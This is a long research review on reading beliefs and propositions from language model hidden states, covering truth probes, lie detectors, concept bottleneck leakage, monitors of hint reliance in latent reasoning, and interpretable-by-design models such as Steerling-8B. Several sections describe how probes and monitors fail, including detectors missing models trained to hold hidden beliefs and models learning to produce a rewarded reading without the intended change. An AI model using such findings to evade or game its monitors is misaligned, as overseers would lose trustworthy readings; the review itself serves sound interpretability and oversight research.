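Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two ways of reading a model's beliefs from its hidden states. The first is Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network that reads the hidden state near the end of a statement and outputs a probability that the statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell had collected about 6,000 short statements on six topics, roughly half of them true, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). Researchers train the probe on all the topics but one and test it on the one left out, to check whether it has found something more general than a feature of one topic.

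On a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, the probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. In the table, "more training" means the probes were also trained on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements about another topic.

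| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

Before the extra training, five of the six results on negated statements were worse than guessing. We would expect this if the probes mostly responded to whether the other words belong together and gave too little weight to "not". A probe that ignored "not" completely would get about 18% of the negated facts right, because it gets about 82% of the originals right and each negation reverses the correct answer.

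Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data would probably fix the problem with negation. Their deeper objection is that many other properties almost coincide with truth on any data that researchers can label. A probe might detect that a statement is true and commonly believed, true and easy to verify online, or accepted by the scientific community. Carefully chosen examples can rule out some of these alternatives, but researchers can only use statements whose truth is clear to them, and such statements tend to be widely believed and easy to check. A few labels are also questionable. The data include the statement that humans have five senses, for instance, and a probe that tracked common belief would do better on such items than one that tracked truth.

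Even a perfect truth probe might not read a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who makes good stock forecasts by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice but don't express his opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern in a network to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

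The third condition is hard to meet when a probe is trained on correct labels. Suppose a model given "Greg is a nurse" wrongly represents Greg as a pilot. A faithful probe should output "pilot", but its training would count that as an error. Similarly, subspaces in Gemma 2 trained on correct answers reproduced the model's mistakes less often than subspaces trained on the model's actual answers.

The second method, from Burns and colleagues, uses no labels. It takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

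$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues had reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets, but Levinstein and Herrmann got only 50% to 57%, although the loss was close to zero. At layer 56, the probe gave an average probability of 0.99 to statements without "not" and 0.01 to statements with it. It had learned to detect negation, which minimises both terms. Burns and colleagues rescale the hidden states to prevent this, but that didn't work here.

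Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no test of coherence can single out truth. If $P$ stands for "commonly believed", the probability that $x$ is true and $P$ holds, plus the probability that $x$ is false or $P$ fails, is also 1. This example is weaker than it looks, because a little-known truth and its negation both fail to be "true and commonly believed", so a probe for that property would give both a low probability and incur a loss. To avoid this, it would have to apply one rule to plain statements and a different rule to negated ones. However, the experiment shows that probes can distinguish plain statements from negated ones, and a simpler property such as "most people believe this" would not need separate rules.

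None of this shows that language models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann think keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, and they treat whether models have beliefs as an empirical question.

### Falsehoods a model might produce

Many of the false statements in Azaria and Mitchell's data are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could reject these as unlikely text without any information about zebras. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original experiment on Llama 2 and OPT models with about 7 billion parameters each, then made the falsehoods harder to spot.

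In their first new test, the researchers filled in each sentence with every alternative value in the dataset and measured how likely each version was under the model. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the most likely tenth, which suggests that the model had learned it. They paired each fact they kept with a false version that was about as likely. In the second test, the models gave free-form answers to trivia questions, ten times each. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers kept the questions that a tested model got right about half the time.

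The table shows accuracy at the best layer for each model and test. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Test statements | Probe trained on | Llama 2 | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 83% | 71% |
| Plausible falsehoods | Original | 74% | 65% |
| Plausible falsehoods | Plausible falsehoods | 77% | 64% |
| Model's own answers | Model's own answers | 59% | 58% |

The second row suggests that the original probes had found more than implausible wording, since they still did much better than guessing with Llama 2. But on statements about animals, where the original falsehoods were especially silly, accuracy with Llama 2 fell from 79% to 58%. (That test had only 116 statements.)

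The probes were nearly useless in the last row, which matters most for anyone who wants to catch a model's errors as it writes. It's less clear what this means for faithfulness. Servedio and colleagues assume that a model that gives a mixture of right and wrong answers has the knowledge but sometimes fails to produce it. But a model that was guessing would also give a mixture, and it would have no settled belief for a probe to find.

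On the original data, the probes did best at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 2 and got worse towards the last layer. Levinstein and Herrmann had probed only the last nine layers of their model, so some of their failures may come from using layers that were too late. Servedio and colleagues did not test negation, so their results don't show whether using an earlier layer would have solved the problem with negation.

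### Wider data and causal tests

One reply to these criticisms is that better data and interventions rule out the rival explanations one by one. In Levinstein and Herrmann's own experiment, the extra training raised accuracy on negated facts by 12 to 23 points. Armstrong and colleagues review other evidence for this view. Marks and Tegmark found that a direction separating true from false statements carried over between different kinds of fact. Zou and colleagues extracted a direction for honesty and used it to steer a model's output, which shows that the direction has a causal effect and is not just a correlate.

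Changing a model's assertions by intervening on a direction doesn't settle what the direction represents. Suppose a model asserts whatever it represents as commonly believed. Pushing its hidden states along the direction for common belief would then change its assertions just as if the direction represented truth. To distinguish the two, researchers need cases where truth and common belief differ, such as popular misconceptions, and the intervention has to produce the result expected if the direction represents truth.

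Armstrong and colleagues offer some evidence that no single direction covers all these cases. They calculated directions for correct answers on science questions, school biology questions, and TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions. In two small models, the three directions were nearly at right angles, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. Probes fitted to different kinds of question would measure largely unrelated things, even though all of them could be called probes for correctness.

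The same work includes an example of a strong signal that was mislabelled. In one version, the researchers subtracted the hidden state for a question with no answer from the hidden state for the question with its correct answer. The resulting direction was very consistent across questions, but using it to choose among options gave the correct answer only 26% to 35% of the time in three small models, below the models' ordinary scores of 35% to 44%. The direction mainly reflected the presence of an answer, whether or not it was correct. When the researchers instead subtracted the hidden state for the question with a wrong answer, the direction was less consistent, but using it gave the correct answer 45% to 67% of the time.

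A more direct test needs models whose beliefs are known by some other means. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that could be verified from their written reasoning. Two detectors were probes on hidden states, one used the model's output probabilities, and one was a judge that read the written reasoning. Across 31 ordinary models prompted to lie, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But on the specially trained models, the first three became much less accurate. Only the judge remained accurate, averaging 82% over true and false cases, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were readable in the reasoning. Probes that learn to recognise lying on request can evidently miss other cases where a model says the opposite of what it believes.

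### How a concept score passes on extra information

Among networks trained to store labelled propositions, concept bottleneck models show leakage most clearly because their answers depend only on the labelled concepts.

Suppose that a bottleneck has one concept, "the wings are black", and has to tell crows, ravens and swans apart. The concept is true of both crows and ravens. A perfect label could identify the swans but would leave the network guessing between the other two, so with equal numbers of each bird it would get two thirds right. But the network passes on a score between 0 and 1, and training may produce these scores:

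| Bird | True concept | Score | Answer | Answer after the concept is set to its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0.9 | crow | crow |
| Raven | 1 | 0.7 | raven | crow |
| Swan | 0 | 0.1 | swan | swan |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept predictions are 100% accurate. But the final stage can learn that 0.9 means a crow and 0.7 means a raven, and it classifies every bird correctly. A user who sees "black wings: 0.7" will probably take it as mild uncertainty about the wings, but the score encodes the species. If the user confirms that a raven's wings are black and sets the score to 1, the answer changes to "crow".

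Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found this kind of leakage in the knee x-ray task. They trained bottlenecks with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a model that received the true value of that concept. When they trained the two parts jointly, the error in the grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the true values. The bottleneck's single number therefore predicted the grade better than the concept it was named after, and almost as well as a joint bottleneck with all ten concepts, which had an error of 0.42. Training the parts separately gave errors much closer to those from the true values, so they recommended independent training.

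Training the concept network separately is not enough to keep other information out of its scores if they stay continuous. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. They had removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were false of every image and the true labels contained no information about the answer. The second network still got 69% right, where guessing would give 50%.

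A score can leak information about which digit an image shows because it reflects how far the image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the 9's score will be slightly higher, although both are clearly not 4s. This leakage can happen even if nothing in training rewards it.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the bottleneck had scores for only two of them. A classifier given the true labels for those two facts could at best rank a random "yes" example above a random "no" example 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. With the bottleneck's scores, the figure was 99.9%, because joint training had encoded the third fact in the other two scores.

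### Measures of leakage

Ordinary accuracy can't reveal leakage, as the bird example shows, so researchers have developed measures based on information theory. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the concepts-task leakage of concept $i$ as

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

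Here $c_i$ is the true concept, $\hat{c}_i$ the network's score and $y$ the correct answer. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I(\cdot, y)$ is how much knowing the concept or the score reduces it. In the bird example, three equally likely species give an uncertainty of 1.58 bits. The true concept removes 0.92 bits and the score removes all 1.58, so the leakage is 0.66/1.58, or 0.42. A second measure, interconcept leakage, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It is above zero if, for example, you can learn more about beak length from the score for black wings than from the true wing colour.

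Parisini and colleagues give an example of why such measures are needed. They trained two bottlenecks on images of simple shapes, setting the weight on the concept labels, $\lambda$, to 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the scores with the true concepts, the first model lost no accuracy, while the second fell 67 percentage points short of what a final stage trained on true concepts achieved. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure.

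Other recent measures approach the problem differently:

- *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and treats any advantage of the second as leakage.
- Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the extra information in the concept representations. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the kind of classifier behind the estimate.
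- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* retrains a model with each image's concept labels taken from another image. The labels then say nothing about the image, so a model that still classifies well must be getting information through some other channel. The new design in that paper showed no sign of leakage on this test or on a second one that supplies the true concepts, but an existing design called LF-CBM leaked strongly.

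A low score can still be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a design that represents each concept by a vector, and 0.108 for a design called ProbCBM. It was only 0.002 for a fourth design, ECBM, which might look like the most trustworthy. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts had no reason to carry extra information. The reading was clean because the network bypassed it. (These figures come from one training run for each design.)

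### Remedies, and a defence of some leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final stage, which would then receive a 1 for both crows and ravens. Parisini and colleagues found that both of their measures were close to zero on every dataset they tried when bottlenecks used rounded concepts and independent training. However, rounding does not make the concept names a full explanation of the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, captured a surprising amount of information about images of digits.

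Giving more weight to the concept labels reduces leakage up to a point. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose but levelled off above zero, and when $\lambda$ was about 10 or more, the models often learned the task poorly or leaked more. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled slot to hold the missing third fact, but the slot did not reliably capture it, and the labelled scores stayed impure. Making the concept representations uncorrelated did not work either, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. Richer representations tend to increase leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that vectors have more room than single scores for information outside the concept.

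Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a network with no concept for scales will be bad at recognising reptiles unless information about scales leaks through. He calls leakage benign if the model is accurate and still responds properly when someone corrects its concepts. To encourage benign leakage, he proposes also training the model to answer correctly when all its concepts have their true values. He accepts that leakage can make corrections less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of data, and that a model may rely on accidental patterns in the leaked information.

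This is a reasonable defence of leaky models as tools, but it doesn't make their readings more informative. In the bird example, extra training might teach the network to treat a corrected score sensibly, but "0.7" would still mean "raven" in ordinary use. Espinosa Zarlenga replies, correctly, that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if important concepts are missing. But each of its scores would at least represent the concept it is labelled with.

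In a language model, the hidden state at a labelled position will always contain much besides WorksAs(Greg, nurse), if only because the network has to continue the text, so complete purity isn't a realistic aim. The decoded proposition can still be faithful, but someone who reads only that proposition doesn't know what else later layers use from that position, and may be wrong about why the answer changes when the hidden state changes.

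### Reading hint-reliance from latent tokens

Most of this evidence concerns each method separately. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Ferreira and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One answered immediately, another wrote out its steps, and two reasoned in latent tokens, one with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT adds step labels to CODI, so comparing the two shows what the labels contribute to monitoring.

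The researchers wanted to detect whether a model had relied on a hint. They added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020" to a question, always with the correct answer. If $\hat{y}_1$ is the model's answer with the hint, $\hat{y}_0$ its answer without it, and $a$ the hinted answer, then

$$Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_1 \neq \hat{y}_0 \text{ and } \hat{y}_1 = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

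so the model counts as relying on the hint only if the hint changed its answer. A monitor sees only the run with the hint and has to judge whether the other run would have ended differently. Correct hints make this difficult, because a model that gives the hinted answer may have worked it out for itself.

The original latent models did not rely on hints in mathematics. A correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. The researchers therefore trained all four versions further on examples with hints and saved copies as the models came to rely on them more. By the end, every version gave the hinted answer more than 93% of the time, while accuracy without hints hardly changed.

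They then trained monitors on several kinds of evidence. Some were language models that read the answer alone, the written steps and the answer, the output of SIM-CoT's decoder, or the ten vocabulary items closest to each latent token. Others were probes on the hidden states at the answer. The metric is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of reliance than to a random case without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

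In each cell, the first number is for new examples from the dataset the monitor was trained on, and the second is for a different dataset of the same general kind. The first numbers are calculated from the second numbers and the average changes the paper reports.

| Model | What the monitor reads | Mathematics | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Answer | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.67 |
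| Immediate answer | Hidden states | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Written steps | Steps and answer | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Written steps | Hidden states | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.64 |
| CODI | Closest vocabulary items | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.63 |
| CODI | Hidden states | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
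| SIM-CoT | Closest vocabulary items | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoded steps | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Hidden states | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.53 |

Reading the decoded steps was barely better than reading the answer alone, and on the second mathematics dataset it was worse. The closest vocabulary items, which need no trained decoder, were more useful in mathematics. The decoder's equations were often well formed but repetitive. For a question about the savings on ice cream and milk, it produced "2*2=4" once and "4*0.5=2" five times, while the model's answer was 6.

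On everyday questions, the decoder turned every latent token into a sentence beginning "People", whatever the question. When the question was where the United States keeps its gold reserve, the decoded steps included "People tend to go to a vacation in a house". One possible reason is that there were only about 7,600 training examples for everyday questions, compared with 386,000 for mathematics. The steps are also less predictable when many different explanations could support one answer. Trained decoders don't always fail like this. The one for CALR recovered most of the intermediate values in arithmetic problems.

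Written steps helped the monitor in mathematics because models that relied on a hint often gave answers that contradicted their steps. For example, one model calculated 80 in its last step and then answered 60. The answer contradicted the last step in 79% of cases where models relied on the hint and 4% of other cases. On everyday questions, the steps failed to mention the chosen option in 26% and 7% of these cases respectively, so a monitor had much less to detect. When the researchers replaced the steps in cases of reliance with steps from random questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, which supports this explanation.

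Probes on the answer's hidden states did best in most settings, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. The clear exception was SIM-CoT on unfamiliar everyday questions, where the probe scored 0.53 and checking whether the answer matched the hint scored 0.63. The probe had presumably learned signs of reliance specific to the first dataset, much as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had learned something that correlated with truth only in plain statements.

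CODI's probe did much better than SIM-CoT's on both sets of everyday questions, but this does not establish that step labels make a model harder to monitor, because the models' training also differed in another way. In the further training for everyday questions, 10% of SIM-CoT's examples contained a wrong hint, compared with 3% of CODI's. The researchers also deliberately trained the models to rely on hints, and a larger model that learned to do so by itself might show different signs.

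The experiment is a limited test of supervised localisation because SIM-CoT's labels were the steps of correct solutions, and none of them recorded whether a hint had changed the answer. A decoder could recover every stored step faithfully without revealing anything about the hint. Ferreira and colleagues suggest reserving some latent tokens and training them directly for monitoring. A designer could run each training question with and without the hint, label it by whether the answer changed, and train one latent token to store that label. Comparing that token with a probe for the same proposition, on unfamiliar questions, would test the two methods on equal terms.

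## What built-in storage costs in labels, accuracy and flexibility

Most experiments on trained-in propositions use small networks and labels for one narrow task. A general language model would need labels for almost anything its text might discuss, and the accuracy it gives up could grow with its size. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger-scale test of both concerns, Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Only 33,732 of its 134,928 built-in concepts have names and labels. The model learned the other 101,196 without either.

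### Labels for 11 billion pieces of text

The researchers found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so they used other models to make one:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each about a paragraph long. A language model wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, covering things like its topic, purpose and tone.
2. They grouped 14 million distinct tags by similarity, discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts. They added 126 labels for tone, demographic groups and matters relevant to AI alignment.
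3. They trained a small classifier on 2.3 million of the chunks and used it to label all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

Labelling on this scale takes about 2% as much compute as training Steerling did. The classifier has about 0.6 billion parameters and uses roughly two operations per parameter per token, so labelling 1.5 trillion tokens takes about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Training Steerling took $7.6 \times 10^{22}$.

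The labels are rough, however. When another language model rated from 1 to 5 how well concepts fitted their chunks, the classifier's labels averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts taken from the original tags. In a small study, people saw only the words most typical of a concept, and in 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable idea. They rated the generated names slightly above names that other people had written for the same words. These tests concern the labels, so they don't establish that Steerling's internal version of a concept matches its name.

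### A bottleneck with room for unnamed content

Steerling places its concepts between the last layer and the output. It writes the hidden state $h$ at each token as a sum:

$$h = \sum_{i} k_i K_i + \sum_{j} u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how active named concept $i$ is, and $K_i$ is the vector the model learned for it. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the corresponding activities and vectors for unlabelled concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The model scores each possible word $y$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with a vector $W_y$, so named concept $i$ adds exactly $k_i K_i^\top W_y$ to the word's score. Training fits the $k_i$ to the labels and pushes the unlabelled concepts towards capturing what the named ones leave out. It also drops $\varepsilon$ at random so that the model relies on it less.

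Gao and colleagues classify concept bottlenecks with an extra unlabelled channel as hybrids, which give up part of a strict bottleneck's guarantee in order to preserve performance. Steerling defines $\varepsilon$ as the remainder, so the sum always equals $h$, even if the named concepts contribute nothing. This equality is therefore not evidence that the concepts matter.

Measuring how much each part contributes to the word scores gives better evidence. Before instruction tuning, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, and $\varepsilon$ for the rest. But this figure includes unlabelled concepts, so the share from named concepts may be much smaller. The model also seems to depend on $\varepsilon$. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text, and guessing gives 25% accuracy. In networks of about a billion parameters, removing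 $\varepsilon$ lowered accuracy on this test from about 36% to 31%.

### Compute and benchmark scores

The concept module accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. To test whether it harms performance more as models grow, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. Some were ordinary left-to-right models, and others, like Steerling, were diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked words and can work on several at once. For both types, loss fell slightly faster with added compute in the models with the module, so there was no sign that any harm grows with scale. Part of this advantage is an artefact, because the fixed list of concepts makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which raises their loss and makes the improvement with compute look faster.

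At full size, the comparison is with other developers' models, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The table gives average scores in per cent, and its two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
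| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling was about six points below the average of the other six models, a respectable result given its smaller compute budget. It then gained much less from instruction tuning than most of the others did. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, Steerling trailed Llama 3 by 4 points before tuning and 29 points after. The gap also widened on the other three benchmarks reported both before and after tuning.

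These comparisons don't isolate the concepts' effect on performance, since the models also differ in their data and training methods. The researchers attribute some of Steerling's weaknesses to other choices, such as including too little mathematics and code and masking too many words late in training. Comparing it with an 8-billion-parameter control trained in the same way without concepts would make the effect much clearer. All the models in the table are also old and small by the standards of late 2026, so the effect on a leading model remains unknown.

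### How well concept edits work

To make Steerling write about a concept, the researchers add a scaled copy of the concept's vector to the hidden states from a chosen layer onwards. They tried this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model gave the resulting text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either average is low.

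| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no edit | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, edit | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, edit | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

At first, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the edit. The researchers attribute this to the absence of edits in Steerling's training. They therefore added short phases in which they inserted a concept's vector at tokens labelled with that concept, and trained the model to activate the concept and favour words typical of it. Like interchange intervention training, this trained the model on the kind of change that researchers would later make. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 and left benchmark results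 almost unchanged.

Edits expressed the concept more strongly than prompts did, but the text was worse. Even after further training, the combined score for edits was no better than prompting's earlier score. Someone who only wants text on a given topic might as well use a prompt. The edits are more useful as evidence that the concept vectors can affect the output, though the effects sometimes don't match the concept's name. For example, subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The researchers now subtract a concept's contribution only from the words it favours.

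### From topics to propositions

Steerling's named concepts are mostly topics, and a label means only that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk. During training, the model's probability that concept $c$ is in a chunk is

$$1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t})$$

where $k_{c,t}$ is the concept's activation at token $t$, and the product covers the chunk's masked tokens. One strong activation anywhere among them is enough. The Greg passage would probably get the same labels if the jobs were swapped, and "Greg is not a nurse" would presumably get the label for nursing. The labels therefore give the model no reason to record who does which job, or whether the text asserts or denies it.

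A designer could try adding whole propositions to the list. Steerling fits 134,928 concept vectors into hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the 4,260 propositions in Feng and colleagues' small world would not need a dimension each. But combining 1,000 names with 1,000 occupations would require a million entries for the WorksAs relation alone. Most would be too rare to learn from examples, and none could cover a person outside those 1,000 names.

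Named concepts could still supply the terms in a proposition. A researcher could read "nurse" and "physicist" from built-in concepts, then use a post-hoc method like Feng and colleagues' to link each job to a person. The linking step would have all the usual weaknesses of post-hoc probing, including fragility with three or more people.

### Readable units without names

Some designs need no labels. They build in units that should be easier to interpret, and researchers work out afterwards what each unit means. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) presents one such design, the ParityTransformer. Before each MLP step, it replaces the hidden state with a combination of a few vectors from a very large fixed dictionary. Each coordinate of a dictionary vector is positive or negative depending on whether certain binary digits of the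 vector's index number contain an even or odd number of ones. This simple rule lets the network calculate the vectors when it needs them instead of storing them. Any two vectors are nearly at right angles, which limits interference between them.

The ParityTransformer is much less efficient to train than an ordinary network. A version with 1.3 billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as an ordinary network trained on 3 billion. Each token also took 1.22 times as long in the faster version of the model, so training took about eight times as long overall. Mack and colleagues put the general range at 8 to 14 times. One likely reason is that the ParityTransformer restricts the input to every MLP, whereas Steerling's concept module acts only once, just before the output.

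In return, researchers could change the network's answers on three simple tasks by editing fewer units than they needed with sparse autoencoders fitted to an ordinary network. But the units were harder to describe in words, scoring 0.80 on an automated test compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder. The attention steps still read the unrestricted hidden states, so information can bypass the units.

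A less demanding approach is to give the units a simple logical form. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) builds MLP units from two feature detectors, $A$ and $B$, each with a value between 0 and 1. One kind of unit computes $AB$, which is high when both features are present. The other computes $A(1-B)$, which is high when $A$ is present and $B$ is absent.

These units are readable only if the detectors give clear answers, so Oskin penalises values near the middle. For a detector value $v$ with mean $\mu$, the average penalty is

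$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{Var}(v)$$

A detector that always outputs 1 receives no penalty but provides no information, and many detectors collapsed in this way. Oskin solved the problem by also requiring each detector's value to vary. After this change, 78% of the detectors in the MLPs gave clear answers that depended on the input. Only about half of the MLP units had outputs that corresponded to a recognisable category of words.

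A unit that detects two features together does not represent a relation between them. A unit that detects mentions of Greg and of nursing would also be active for a text in which Greg is mentioned but Laura is the nurse. However, editing these units had much more local effects than editing ordinary neurons, so a designer who found a unit for some feature could change it with little effect elsewhere.

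Oskin reports that this legibility does not reduce overall quality. The evidence in the companion paper, *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), comes from models with 125 million parameters and one training run per design. One design was worse than the baseline at predicting the last words of passages, and some mixtures of bounded and ordinary attention heads failed to train. Oskin also found that discouraging units from being active together makes concepts easier to edit. It may also make models worse at handling unfamiliar combinations, but this has not yet been measured.

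### Labels before training or after it

The two methods don't differ clearly in how many labels they need. Both have worked with fewer than a hundred labelled examples in some experiments, though Steerling and SIM-CoT used far more. Labels can also improve accuracy, as they did for SIM-CoT, but strict labels may stop a latent token from representing several possible lines of reasoning at once.

The timing of the labels is a bigger difference. A developer can fit a probe for a new concern after a model's release, but to build in the same proposition, the developer has to label training text, train the model further, and then check that nothing else has got worse. Steerling's designers had to settle their list before training, and only eight of its labels cover what they call alignment-relevant categories. More than a third of the concepts belong to science, because the list follows the topics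 of the training text. (Nothing prevents a developer from fitting probes to Steerling as well, so built-in concepts do not rule out later additions.)

Built-in storage has the advantage when a developer trains one model after another. A probe is fitted to a particular set of weights, so if the model changes, the developer has to test the probe again and often refit it. Oskin counts this upkeep among the main drawbacks of post-hoc methods. Refitting usually takes much less compute than training a model, even for an activation oracle, but the work adds up across many probes and frequent releases, especially if someone has to find the best layer again each time.

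Steerling's list of concepts and its method for calculating their contributions stay the same from one training run to the next, so software that uses them should work with a retrained model. However, concept number 500 may not mean the same thing in the retrained model as it did in the original. A developer would need fresh labelled examples to check this, just as with a probe.

### Further training

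Developers usually adapt a language model after its main training, first by fine-tuning it on example conversations and then often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A proposition stored at a chosen position is much less useful if this later training moves it or changes its meaning. No known experiment has stored named propositions in a language model, continued training without the label loss, and then checked whether the propositions are still readable and whether the model still uses them.

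Steerling's instruction tuning comes closest to such a test, but the researchers kept the concept losses on throughout and labelled the new training conversations with the same classifier. The results therefore show only what happens when supervision continues.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting concept labels | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unlabelled concepts | 1.546 | 2.863 |
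| Share of word scores from concepts | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concept names and favoured words (1 to 5) | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The second row clearly worsened, because the unlabelled concepts duplicated more of what the named ones contained. The last two rows improved slightly. The error in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because it is averaged over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk has about eight labels, as in the classifier's held-out test, a model that made no use of the text and gave every concept the same small probability would also score about 0.002.

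The overlap had already risen sharply in the last third of Steerling's main training, despite a loss meant to discourage it. The researchers attribute this to heavier masking and to the model's increasing use of its own predicted concepts instead of the correct labels.

Steerling has had no reinforcement learning. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward a model for the concepts it uses to reach a decision as well as for what it writes. Using a reading as a training target, whether from a probe or a built-in label, can make that reading less reliable, because the model may learn to produce the rewarded reading without the change it was supposed to indicate.
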